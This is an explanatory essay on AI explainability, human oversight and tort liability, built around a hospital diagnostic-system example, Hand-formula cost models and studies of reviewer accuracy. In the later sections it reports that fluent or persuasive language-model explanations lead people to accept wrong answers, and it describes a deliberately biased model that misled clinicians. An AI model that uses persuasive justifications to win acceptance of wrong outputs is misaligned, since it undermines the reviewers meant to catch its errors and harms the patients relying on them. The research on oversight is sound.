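# Explainable AI, Human Oversight and Liability for Harm

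## What do explainability, human oversight and liability mean?

Explainable AI is a field of research and policy that aims to explain the outputs of AI systems in a way people can understand and use. Civil liability is the part of the law that decides who pays when one party harms another. Explainability matters for liability because many AI systems are opaque, and even their developers often cannot trace how an input led to an output. This makes it hard for a user to judge whether to trust the output and, if harm follows, for a court to decide whose mistake it was. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) cites a 2019 survey in which 73 of 84 prominent AI strategy documents mentioned transparency or explainability. Some writers on liability go further and want the law to require explainable systems, or at least favour them, so that fewer people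 are harmed and courts can assign blame when someone is.

Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic system from a software company. The system marks each chest scan as suspicious or clear. A doctor looks at the scan and the system's output, and can accept or override the output. The system marks a scan as clear even though it shows an early tumour. The doctor accepts the output, and the patient starts treatment eight months late. The company is the provider, the hospital is the deployer, the doctor is the reviewer and the patient is the victim. (Older legal writing calls the provider the "manufacturer" or "producer", and the deployer the "operator" or "user".) A victim can also be someone who had no dealings with the system, such as a pedestrian run over by a partly automated car.

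### Explanations

*Explainability matters* (Wei, Verona and colleagues, 2025), a paper on liability in healthcare, describes two extremes of how much explanation a system could give a doctor. An "Oracle" returns only the word "clear". An "AI Colleague" justifies its conclusion as precisely as another doctor would, so that the reviewer can check the reasoning against medical guidelines. Real systems lie in between. The paper also distinguishes interpretability from explainability. A coloured map of the regions that influenced the system shows only the machine's view of the scan, and it becomes an explanation when a doctor can connect it with something she knows about lungs.

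Developers can build an interpretable model, which is simple enough in structure for a person to read its workings directly, or they can add explanations afterwards. One example of an interpretable model is a score sheet that adds points for the size of a nodule, its outline and the patient's age. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) defines a post-hoc explanation as one produced by a secondary procedure that is applied to a finished model to approximate or summarise its behaviour. Some of these procedures score how much each input contributed to the output. Others look for a small change in the input that would have reversed the output. A language model's account of its own answer is also post-hoc. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), most research concerns post-hoc methods because opaque models often outperform interpretable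 ones. However, post-hoc explanations may not be faithful, meaning that they may not match what in fact produced the output.

Explanations also differ in scope, which *GFGE* (2026), a framework for classifying explanation methods, lists as a standard distinction. A global explanation covers the behaviour of the whole model, for example, that the diagnostic system gives great weight to a nodule's diameter and little to its position. A local explanation covers a single output, for example, that this scan came out clear because the nodule measured under six millimetres. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) matches global explanations with the people who develop and validate a system, and local ones with the people who operate it or are affected by its decisions. The hospital's purchasing committee and the doctor using the system therefore need different explanations from the same company. Most explanations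 today come from methods that are both local and post-hoc, according to *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025).

What an explanation should contain also depends on who reads it. A reviewer needs it before deciding and has perhaps a minute to read it. The person affected gets it afterwards and wants to know whether to contest the result or what to do differently next time. In the EU, Article 86 of the AI Act gives affected people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in certain consequential decisions. *Acting with AI* (2026) gives hiring and benefits as examples. American credit law is older and more exact. A lender that turns down an applicant must state the specific, principal reasons, and these must be the factors it really considered. According to O'Shaughnessy, the rules suggest that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.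 One accepted method is to name the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average applicant.

Courts are the third audience. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, asked what American law already demands when it makes human beings explain themselves. They looked at fields as far apart as divorce, discrimination and criminal sentencing. The occasions for an explanation varied a great deal, but its content varied much less: it has to let an outsider judge how far a particular input influenced the result. On their account an explanation should answer at least one of these questions:

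- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
- Why did two similar-looking cases get different decisions, or two different-looking cases the same one?

The patient's lawyer might ask whether the system gave any weight to the shadow in the left lung, whether it would have flagged the same scan from an older patient, and why it flagged a nearly identical scan the week before. Asking whether a different fact would have changed the result, as the second question does, is most useful when the same information can be used both properly and improperly. A diagnostic system may properly consider age, but it should not pass over a visible tumour because the patient is young.

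These questions can be stated formally. The AI system takes an input *x* and returns an output *ŷ*. The explanation is a simple rule that takes the same *x* and returns its own prediction *ỹ*. Doshi-Velez and colleagues count the explanation as locally faithful if *ỹ* equals *ŷ* for this *x* and still does when *x* changes a little, for example when the patient's age goes up by five years and everything else stays the same. A regulator could measure how often the rule and the system agree, and require a certain rate of agreement instead of perfection. The test depends on which changes count as small. An explanation of a mistake about a frail, elderly patient should hold for a similar patient who is slightly less frail, but it need not hold for a young one.

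Developers also have to plan for explanations in advance. The system receives the scan as pixel values while the lawyer asks about tumours, so the developer has to train the system to connect the two. This is easiest when the relevant terms are known beforehand, but in litigation they usually emerge later. A doctor who is sued can still give her reasons afterwards, whereas an AI system can do so only if someone designed it to keep a record of each decision.

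Explaining a decision in this sense is different from disclosing the system's code. The patient's lawyer would learn little from the code, just as they would learn little from a recording of the doctor's neurons. A bank's critics can find out whether race affected a loan decision without seeing inside the model, by resubmitting the same application with only the race changed. Doshi-Velez and colleagues therefore think companies can explain decisions and still keep their trade secrets.

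Documentation records how people built and tested a system. The US Federal Reserve's guidance on model risk, one of O'Shaughnessy's cases, recommends that banks write down their design choices, data sources and assumptions. Similar documentation for the diagnostic system might show that the company trained it on very few scans of young women, but it would not explain why the system classified this patient's scan as clear.

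A good accuracy figure is not an explanation either. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that statistics cannot settle blame for a single decision. If the system finds 94 per cent of tumours, it may have missed the patient's tumour through bad luck or through the company's carelessness, and the figure would be the same in both cases. The figure may still be an excellent reason to buy the system, and statistics can expose discrimination that no single case would reveal.

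Explanations take time and money. A doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes, but she would also see fewer patients, so the medical profession asks this of new graduates but not of experienced doctors. Doshi-Velez and colleagues conclude that, for now, AI systems should have to explain their decisions only where the law would require a human to.

### Human oversight

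The doctor in the example is there to catch the system's errors. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, takes human oversight to mean that at least one person actively monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. Its paper, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), uses the word "meaningful" only for involvement that improves the decisions and is more than a formality. A doctor who has twenty seconds per scan and must justify every override to her head of department provides little oversight, even though she is present. EU law turns parts of this idea into duties for providers and deployers.

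Oversight can fail through overreliance or false override. Overreliance means accepting a wrong output that a check could have exposed, and automation bias is the tendency to do so. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, regardless of their experience. A false override means rejecting a correct output. The EDPS regards a decision as automated in effect if the reviewer accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it, no matter who signs the decision. It therefore wants systems to give operators a confidence score and a clear rationale to evaluate.

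The order in which the doctor and the system work also matters. Radiology research cited by Wei and colleagues found that doctors keep the most independence when the system reads the scan second, after they have formed a view. They keep less when it reads first or filters out the scans it classifies as clear. At the far end, the system acts on its own result, for example by removing the patient from the follow-up list, and there may be no reviewer to receive an explanation. This distinction between recommending and acting is central to how *Acting with AI* assigns liability.

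### Three rules of liability

Most of the relevant law is tort law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* (2003) describes a tort suit as one in which someone who has suffered a wrong asks a court for redress from whoever committed it. The victim needs no contract with the wrongdoer. Countries whose law descends from England's developed tort law largely through court decisions, while continental European countries have detailed civil codes. Each EU member state keeps its own rules. The European Commission proposed a directive to harmonise parts of fault-based liability for AI but withdrew it in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* file.

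Negligence is the ordinary rule. A person is negligent if they fail to take reasonable care, and the victim has to prove that failure, the damage, and a causal link between them (Buiten, de Streel and Peitz, 2022, *The Law and Economics of AI Liability*). Doctors are usually held to the standard of a conscientious average doctor in the same situation. The patient must show that such a doctor would have spotted the tumour despite the system's "clear" result, and that earlier treatment would have helped. Causation is often harder to prove, since the disease might have taken the same course anyway. France, Italy and many American states ease this difficulty by compensating patients for a lost chance of recovery. The hospital's position can differ from the doctor's. Wei and colleagues note that patients' claims against European hospitals usually fall under contract law, which typically presumes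 fault and requires the defendant to prove diligence.

Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the damage however careful it was. The victim must prove the damage and its connection with the defendant's activity, animal or machine. Legislators apply the rule to nuclear plants, for example, and in many countries to motor vehicles. According to Buiten and colleagues, the usual justification is that whoever creates a special risk and profits from it should bear its cost. In exchange, the law often limits the kinds of damage or the sums that victims can recover. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, recommends strict liability for high-risk AI systems, with a single operator answerable to the victim. Under such a rule, the patient would have to connect the late treatment with the system's output, but she would not have to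 show that anybody had been careless. The defendant's reasons for acting as it did would not affect whether it owed her compensation.

Product liability falls on the provider and sits between the other two. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The claimant need not prove fault, but she must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, though courts presume some of this in certain circumstances. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Whether a missed tumour meets that test is open to argument. Wei and colleagues observe that one might call it poor performance rather than a lack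 of safety. But the directive requires courts to consider any failure of a product whose purpose is to prevent damage, and a patient's lawyer would surely argue that this describes a system for finding cancer early. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, so an applicant whose only loss is a loan denied by a bank's faulty system needs another basis for a claim.

American product liability remains strict for manufacturing defects, where a single item departs from its design. For defects of design or warning, *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a drift back towards negligence, in which the plaintiff has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed or that the warnings were inadequate. A diagnostic system that misses a type of tumour in every hospital that uses it looks like it has a design defect, so a plaintiff would probably have to prove one of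 these things despite the "strict" label.

### What liability is for

Economists see liability mainly as deterrence. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to spend money on precautions, until further precautions would cost more than the harm they prevent. Buiten and colleagues reason this way, and the same reasoning underlies the model of care on which much of the case for explainability rests.

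Bertolini puts compensation first because he doubts that liability deters much. He cites American makers of small aircraft, whom Congress shielded from product liability claims. By his account, the number of accidents had not changed twenty years later. Those makers still had to obey strict safety regulations and had reputations to protect, so the example is weaker evidence about products that reach the market without inspection. Bertolini also wants a rule that is cheap to run. If it is clear in advance who will pay, fewer disputes go to court, and companies can insure the risk and include the cost in their prices.

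Many philosophers object that both accounts ignore the wrong done to the patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the historically dominant economic view with theories based on justice, rights and duties. On these theories, whoever wronged the patient owes her compensation even if the payment makes no later patient safer. These aims can conflict. Under a strict liability rule, the patient may be paid quickly and at low cost without anyone establishing whether she was treated carelessly.

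### The argument for requiring explanations

Wei and colleagues want the authorities that certify diagnostic systems to consider explainability as well as accuracy. The general argument for putting explainability into law has four premises:

1. Explanations help reviewers find errors in a system's output.
2. When reviewers find more errors, victims suffer less harm for the same effort of care.
3. Explanations also help courts place fault and help victims prove their claims.
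4. Providers and deployers will supply too little explainability unless the law requires or rewards it.

The conclusion is that the law should do one or the other. Parts of the argument can stand alone. For example, someone who doubts that explanations help busy doctors much may still want them in court. Someone else may accept all these benefits but see no need for a statute because hospitals would pay extra for an explainable system anyway. The premise about undersupply is meant to answer that objection.

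## How could an explanation lower harm at the same level of care?

Herbosch (2025) supports the second premise of the argument in a sentence and a footnote of *Liability for AI Agents*, reasoning that explainability makes oversight easier, so the same amount of oversight prevents more harm. This sounds plausible, but whether it is true depends on how reviewers respond to explanations and on what else changes when a hospital buys an explainable system. The economic model of accidents shows how much each factor matters.

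### The economic model of accidents

Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, takes the social goal to be minimising the sum of the cost of care and the expected harm from accidents. If *x* is the amount spent on care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident at that level of care and *h* the harm an accident would cause, this sum is *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. In one of his examples, an accident causes a loss of 100. Without care, the probability of an accident is 15 per cent, so expected harm is 15. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the probability to 10 per cent, for a total of 13. High care costs 6 and lowers it to 8 per cent, for a total of 14. Moderate care is best, although high care would prevent more accidents.

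Under strict liability, the injurer pays for both the care and the harm, so the level of care that is cheapest for society is also cheapest for him. Under negligence, if the court requires moderate care, he will spend 3 on it to avoid an expected bill of 15. Both rules lead to the same level of care in this simple model, but under negligence the court has to know what each level costs and how well it prevents harm.

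American lawyers learn a formula for setting that standard, which comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944 a barge loaded with flour broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker and sank. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because the attendant had left 21 hours earlier. Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (*P*), the gravity of the resulting injury (*L*) and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). The owner is liable if *B* < *PL*. Hand put no figures on the three. He held that in a crowded wartime harbour, where tugs were constantly moving barges, the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

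Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so Weil, in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, reads *P* as how much the precaution reduces the probability of injury. Sarel, in *Restraining ChatGPT*, applies the formula in this way to a developer who could review his code for another hour before releasing it. The review would lower the probability of a $20,000 harm from 10 to 9 per cent. This reduces the expected harm by $200, so the developer should do the review unless he could earn more than $200 by spending the hour on something else. Li, Faure and Havu (2022), in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, use the marginal version of the test, in which care increases until the next small step costs as much as it saves.

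What one party should do also depends on what others do. *The Hand Rule And United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* (Feldman and Kim, 2002) gives the example of a 10 per cent risk of losing $1,000, which the injurer can remove for $60 and the victim can halve for $40. If the victim does nothing, the injurer's $60 prevents an expected loss of $100, and he is negligent if he does not spend it. If the victim has already spent $40, the same $60 prevents an expected loss of only $50. (Most modern economists judge each party on the assumption that the other behaved efficiently, whatever the other did.) In the same way, how long a doctor should spend on a scan depends on how accurate the provider has made the system and what explanations it supplies.

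### Adding explanations

A doctor who sees only the word "clear" has to read the scan herself to check it. Herbosch points out that her training lets her do this, whereas a client who uses an AI tool in place of a lawyer may have no way of checking the advice. The doctor could prevent nearly all the harm by reading every scan in full, but then the hospital would gain little from the system. If the system reports that it classified the scan as clear because the only nodule measured under six millimetres, she can measure that nodule and look for a second one. This should take less time than reading the scan without an explanation.

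The following example uses invented numbers. A diagnostic system is wrong in a share *q* = 10 per cent of cases, and an error that the reviewer does not catch costs *D* = $10,000. (A late cancer diagnosis would usually cost much more.) Review costs *k* = $2 a minute. After *x* minutes, a share exp(−*ax*) of the errors is still uncaught, where *a* stands for the productivity of review. Without explanations *a* is 0.1, which means that each minute catches roughly a tenth of the errors that are left. With explanations *a* is 0.2. The cost per case, including harm, is then:

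*kx* + *qD* exp(−*ax*)

If nobody reviews the output, expected harm is $1,000 per case. Five minutes of review reduces it to about $607 without explanations and $368 with them. The hospital pays $10 for the doctor's time either way, but explanations reduce the expected harm to patients by about $239 per case. Herbosch describes this effect.

Five minutes is far too short with these numbers. A sixth minute would cost $2 and prevent about $58 of harm without explanations, or $67 with them. The doctor should continue until another minute prevents only $2 of harm. Since a minute prevents roughly *a* times the remaining harm, she reaches this point when the remaining harm is *k*/*a*. The best review time is therefore ln(*aqD*/*k*)/*a*.

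| Per case (invented numbers) | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm after 5 minutes of review | $607 | $368 |
| Best review time | 39 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Expected harm at the best review time | $20 | $10 |
| Review cost plus expected harm at that time | $98 | $56 |

Explanations reduce both the optimal review time and the harm. Without explanations, the thirtieth minute of review prevents about $5 of harm, so the doctor should spend it. With them, it prevents about 55 cents, because she has already found nearly everything, and her time is better spent on another patient. If a hospital adopted explanations and cut its reviews from 39 minutes to 23, its patients would be safer than before. Shorter reviews are therefore not in themselves a sign that oversight has failed, although a court might suspect negligence if it learned of the cut.

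In other cases explanations make more review worthwhile. Suppose the hospital also uses a system to sort routine letters, with the same error rate, and an uncaught error costs only $150. Expected harm is $15 per letter. Without explanations, the first minute of review would prevent at most $1.50 of harm and cost $2, so the hospital should accept the output unread. With explanations, about two minutes of review are worthwhile, and expected harm falls to $10. Economists would call explanations a substitute for care with the scans and a complement to care with the letters. A small improvement in explanations lengthens the best review time when *aqD*/*k* is below *e*, about 2.7, and shortens it when the ratio is above *e*. For the scans, the ratio is 50 even without explanations.

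Explanations are worth most to a deployer that reviews too little. They save $239 per case if the doctor spends five minutes regardless, but only $42 if the hospital would otherwise have chosen the best review time of 39 minutes per scan, so such a hospital should pay no more than that for them. However, rushed doctors also have the least time to read explanations. If reading one takes half of the five minutes, and the doctor checks the scan at the higher rate for only the other half, expected harm returns to $607.

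An explanation can also help by showing the doctor which cases to check, even if it doesn't make each check faster. Buiten and colleagues observe that errors by AI systems may be less predictable to people than other errors, so a supervisor may not know when to intervene. Suppose the explanations let the doctor recognise half of the outputs as safe, and all the errors are in the other half. She can then spend ten minutes on each doubtful scan and none on the rest. Her average is still five minutes per scan and her productivity is still 0.1, but expected harm falls to $368, the same as if her productivity had doubled. If a tenth of the errors are among the outputs she doesn't check, expected harm is about $431, still well below $607.

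### How the gain can disappear

Explanations could also make reviewers worse at finding errors, if a fluent justification makes a wrong output more convincing. Researchers have tested this possibility in experiments. If explanations lower *a* from 0.1 to 0.06, expected harm after five minutes of review rises from $607 to about $741. Patients would be worse off than with no explanations, even though the hospital's records would show the same five minutes and a reason next to every output.

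The doctor may also shorten her review because the reasons look sound. If explanations have really doubled her productivity, she can cut her review from five minutes to two and a half without leaving patients worse off than they were without explanations. At two minutes, expected harm is $670. A cut from 39 minutes to 23 was harmless because the doctor still caught 99 per cent of the errors, but at two minutes she catches only a third. Judging a cut in review time therefore requires knowing how many errors reviewers still catch.

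Explanations could also add harm through false overrides, in which the doctor rejects a correct output. The system is right in 90 per cent of cases, so even a small rate of false overrides affects many patients. Suppose that explanations lead the doctor to reject 1 per cent of correct outputs, with each mistake costing $10,000, for instance because a healthy patient has an unnecessary operation. This adds $90 of harm per case. At five minutes of review, the gain from explanations shrinks from $239 to $149, and it disappears if the doctor wrongly rejects about 2.7 per cent of correct outputs. At the best review times the gain was only $42, so the added $90 of harm would exceed it. An experiment that counts only the errors reviewers catch would not measure this harm.

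The explainable system may also be less accurate. The size of this loss in practice, and whether a deployer must consider it when choosing a system, are questions for the law of negligence, but the model can be used to calculate how high the error rate can be before the explainable system causes more expected harm than the opaque one. With five minutes of review, and an opaque system with an error rate of 10 per cent, this limit is about 16.5 per cent. It is about 11 per cent with one minute of review and about 27 per cent with ten, because explanations have no effect on outputs that nobody reviews. A hospital where doctors glance at the output for a minute should therefore accept hardly any loss of accuracy in exchange for explanations.

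These problems may each be tolerable alone but still matter in combination. With an error rate of 14 per cent and false overrides in 1 per cent of correct cases, expected harm after five minutes is about $601. The gain almost disappears, even though explanations have doubled the doctor's ability to find errors.

### What victims can do for themselves

Victims can sometimes prevent harm too. In another of Shavell's examples, care costs the injurer 3 and the victim 2, and an accident again causes a loss of 100. The probability of an accident is 15 per cent if neither takes care, 12 per cent if only the victim does, 10 per cent if only the injurer does and 6 per cent if both do. Total costs are lowest, at 11, when both take care.

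A patient who does not know that a system read her scan cannot do anything about its errors. Herbosch argues that leaving the loss with such victims cannot make them more careful, and that this is a reason to make developers and deployers pay. But a patient who is told the reasons for a result can check them against what she knows. If the hospital tells her that the scan was clear because the system found a single nodule of under six millimetres, she may remember that another hospital measured it at nine and ask for a second reading. The explanation would come after the decision, but early enough to avoid most of the eight-month delay. Similarly, a loan applicant may be better able than any reviewer to notice that the bank has the wrong income on file.

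Giving patients the reasons for a diagnosis is most useful where the doctor's review leaves the most errors. After five minutes of review with explanations, expected harm is $368 per case. If patients who know the reasons catch a tenth of the remaining errors, they prevent about $37 of harm per case. After 23 minutes of review, they would prevent only $1, which would hardly be worth the time it takes to read the letter. But many patients lack the knowledge to question a diagnosis, and some healthy patients will worry and ask for scans they do not need.

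Victims also need a reason to act. Sarel describes a lawyer who relies on ChatGPT and could check its answers elsewhere. Under strict liability, where the developer must pay for any harm, the lawyer has no financial reason to check unless courts reduce or refuse compensation to careless victims. If the developer pays only when negligent, the lawyer bears the loss from errors that remain despite the developer's care, and so will want to check. Patients need these incentives less because, as Shavell notes, people already have reason enough to avoid injuries that money cannot fully compensate. But a hospital that explained its decisions could try to reduce or avoid compensation by arguing that the patient should have spotted the mistake. It would usually be unreasonable to expect that of someone without medical training.

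### Where the model falls short

In the example, everyone knows how productive review is, but a real court would have to estimate it. Li and colleagues note that the opacity of AI systems already makes it hard to assess how likely harm is. If a court believed that explanations had doubled the productivity of review when they had not changed it, the court would accept 23 minutes as sufficient, and expected harm would be $100 per case instead of $20.

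The court also sees only part of the care a reviewer takes. In Shavell's example, a court can establish how fast a driver was going but not how often he looked in his mirror. Under negligence, he has a reason to drive at the right speed but no legal reason to check the mirror, because the court cannot include it in the standard. Under strict liability, he has a reason to do both. A hospital's software can record how long a doctor had a scan open and whether she clicked on the explanation, but it cannot easily record whether she thought about it. If courts treat these records as proof of care, doctors may learn to produce good records. Explanations may help a little if the doctor has to write down why she agreed with them, though a busy doctor can copy the system's reasons.

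The exponential formula also assumes that a doctor would find every error if she looked for long enough, but some tumours are invisible on a scan even to an expert. If review could never reveal a fifth of the system's errors, $200 of expected harm would remain per case, and explanations would reduce only the rest. To reduce the $200, the provider would have to build a more accurate system or the hospital would have to order a different test.

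The model also leaves out the number of cases. Sarel gives the example of a developer who can launch one or two algorithms, each of which causes $2,000 of expected harm even after $100 of precautions. Only the first is worth launching, because it earns $2,500 and the second earns $1,000. A careful developer who is liable only for negligence will launch both, since he pays for the precautions and the victims bear the harm. Weil criticises the Hand formula for this reason. He adds that courts rarely ask whether someone should have chosen a less dangerous way of doing the same thing, such as driving a small car instead of a large one. Cheaper review could have a similar effect in the hospital. If explanations halve the harm per scan but the hospital then uses the system on three times as many patients, total harm from its errors goes up. That may still be a good outcome if those patients would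 otherwise have had no scan.

Under negligence, the hospital and its patients also share the benefit of explanations. If the court lowers the standard from 39 minutes to 23, the hospital saves about $32 of review time per case and the patients gain about $10 from reduced harm. Under strict liability, the hospital would gain the whole $42 because it also pays for the harm. If the court still requires 39 minutes, a hospital liable only for negligence saves nothing and has no financial reason to buy explanations.

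All these figures depend on the price assigned to an error. A death, or a loan refused because of the applicant's race, has no market price, and mispricing it distorts the standard of care. If a missed tumour really causes $100,000 of harm and the hospital plans for $10,000, the remaining expected harm is $200 without explanations and $100 with them, in each case ten times what the hospital intended. The best review times would have been about 62 minutes without explanations and 35 minutes with them.

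Even if the prices are correct, one can object to adding up costs and harms that fall on different people. In *The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, Atiq proposes comparing the largest burden any one person would bear with the precaution to the largest burden any one person would bear without it. Jotwell's review, *Does the Hand Formula Express Efficiency or Justice or Both*, gives the example of a company that could spend $1,001 to avoid a 10 per cent risk of a $10,000 loss to a single resident. The usual formula does not require the precaution, because it costs $1 more than the resident's expected loss of $1,000. But if 100 shareholders share the cost, each loses about $10, far less than the resident's expected loss, so on Atiq's test the company should take the precaution. The same test could require a hospital to continue its reviews well past 39 minutes if only its owners bore the cost. In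 practice, other patients would have to wait longer for their scans, and one of them might bear the larger burden.

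## Do explanations help people catch AI errors?

An AI system that is often right can improve a doctor's decisions without explaining its output. The first premise of the argument is that explanations also help her find the cases where the system is wrong. To test this, an experiment must compare people who see the output and an explanation with people who see only the output.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 27 articles on classification tasks. People who had an AI system with explanations outperformed people with no system by 0.52 standard deviations, and people who saw only the system's output by 0.09 (7,706 participants). A gain of 0.09 is about one percentage point of accuracy if scores vary as much as they did in a later experiment on used-car prices, where the standard deviation was about 11.5 points. In studies with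 a low risk of bias, adding explanations to the output improved performance by 0.05, which could be due to chance. The few studies with a high risk of bias reported 0.28. The type of explanation made no significant difference, whether it ranked the inputs by importance, showed similar cases or described a change that would have reversed the output.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, had reached a similar result from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly changed how well people and AI systems did together. On average the combination did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Their relative skill mattered a great deal. In one study, people alone classified 81 per cent of bird photographs correctly, and 90 per cent with a system that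 was right 73 per cent of the time. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with a system that was again right 73 per cent of the time, so the system would have done better without them. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI with 420 papers, which AI agents found and coded. People gained more from working with AI when it explained its output. This is limited support for the first premise, because the gain is measured against people working without AI, and the experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. They call the finding exploratory, and Haag's direct comparison is better evidence for judging the premise.

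### Errors caught and correct outputs rejected

Accuracy can rise because reviewers catch more of the AI's errors or because they wrongly override it less often, and only catching more errors supports the first premise. Bansal and colleagues (2021) studied whether explanations help a person and an AI system perform better together than either does alone. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports that the explanations in the 2021 study made people more willing to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

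In their own experiment, Mishra and colleagues counted the two kinds of mistake separately. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria who had bought or valued used cars whether the prices in 16 listings were reasonable or too high. Everyone saw photographs, specifications and advice from the language model GPT-5.1, which was right in 75 per cent of cases. Some participants also read a short explanation of the advice, and some saw two additional verdicts, one based only on the photographs and one only on the specifications.

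Explanations raised overall accuracy by about 3 percentage points. Participants who read them rejected 25.4 per cent of the correct advice, compared with 30.1 per cent among those who did not. They also rejected 37.7 per cent of the wrong advice, compared with 40.0 per cent, a difference that chance could explain. The gain therefore came from rejecting less correct advice, and participants do not seem to have become better at finding errors. The additional verdicts reduced the share of wrong advice that participants rejected from 41.9 to 35.8 per cent. Participants took agreement between the photographs and the specifications as proof that the advice was right, although the researchers had picked the listings so that agreement was unrelated to whether it was. In a real system the two would often be related, and the additional verdicts might then do less harm.

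With explanations and additional verdicts, participants made 7.2 fewer false overrides per 100 listings than with the advice alone, but missed 2.0 more errors. This is an improvement if both mistakes are equally harmful, but not if a missed error is more than 3.6 times as harmful as a false override, as a missed tumour surely is compared with an unnecessary second scan. Even with the extra information, participants were right 66.9 per cent of the time and would have done better to accept all the advice.

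False overrides may generally be more common than missed errors. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found people relying too little on AI more often than too much. If so, explanations can help a deployer by stopping reviewers from overriding correct outputs. But that is different from catching the system's errors, which a hospital may be paying a doctor to do.

### Explanations written by language models

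A language model can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested how this affects people in a study of 308 American adults. Each participant answered eight difficult factual questions, choosing between two answers after seeing a reply from a fictitious assistant called Theta. Half of Theta's replies were wrong. ChatGPT wrote the explanations, and some replies also linked to mostly accurate web pages. The table shows participants' average accuracy and time across Theta's right and wrong replies.

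| What came with Theta's answer | Overall accuracy | Errors caught | Correct answers rejected | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.5% | 21.8% | 32.8% | 58 seconds |
| Explanation | 47.7% | 17.2% | 21.8% | 64 seconds |
| Links to sources | 52.6% | 31.8% | 26.6% | 79 seconds |
| Explanation and links | 51.5% | 23.1% | 20.1% | 82 seconds |

Explanations again reduced false overrides, and this time participants caught fewer errors as well. Links improved both figures, but adding an explanation to the links cancelled most of the gain in errors caught. In terms of the economic model, explanations lowered the productivity of review, *a*, from about 0.28 to 0.18 per minute. Links left it at about 0.28. Participants with links caught more errors because they spent longer on Theta's wrong answers, 83 seconds instead of 53. (This is a rough calculation, because some people who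 rejected a wrong answer were probably guessing.)

Most participants, 189 of the 308, never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, those who opened one got the question right 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who did not. Careful people may be more likely to open links, so the links may have helped less than this difference suggests.

A few explanations contradicted themselves. One of Theta's put Brazil's share of South America's population at more than two-thirds, but gave figures of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Participants caught 30.3 per cent of the errors when the explanation contradicted itself and 16.7 per cent when it was consistent. Explanations can therefore expose mistakes, but here they did so because ChatGPT's justifications for its wrong answers were poor. A model with more consistent explanations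 would have given participants fewer contradictions to find.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found that explanations made people follow a language model more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and did not change their overall accuracy. The 320 online participants read short profiles and predicted whether a person earned more than a certain sum, or whether a student would pass a course. All of them saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right in roughly 70 per cent of cases, and some also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Participants learned the correct answer after each of 20 trials, feedback that might have helped them learn to see through fluent arguments. The more persuasive explanations may also have slowed decisions and made good and bad predictions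 harder to tell apart, though this comes from an exploratory analysis. The recorded times leave out much of the reading, because timing began only once the whole explanation was on the screen.

A model could instead explain why it is unsure of its verdict. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared explanations of uncertainty, explanations of the verdict, and no explanation in a task where people assessed claims. Participants found both kinds of explanation helpful, but neither changed how often they accepted wrong verdicts.

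### Clinicians

Most online participants earn a flat fee and lose nothing if they are wrong. Clinicians are closer to the reviewers lawmakers have in mind, because they know the subject and are used to being responsible for their decisions.

The most direct test on clinicians is a randomised trial from 2023, led by Jabbour, in which 457 American hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Their accuracy without AI was 73.0 per cent. A standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with image-based explanations. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with explanations. That improvement of about 2 points could be chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a small further loss to a recovery of 7 points. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite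 explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians mostly could not use this evidence that the model was wrong.

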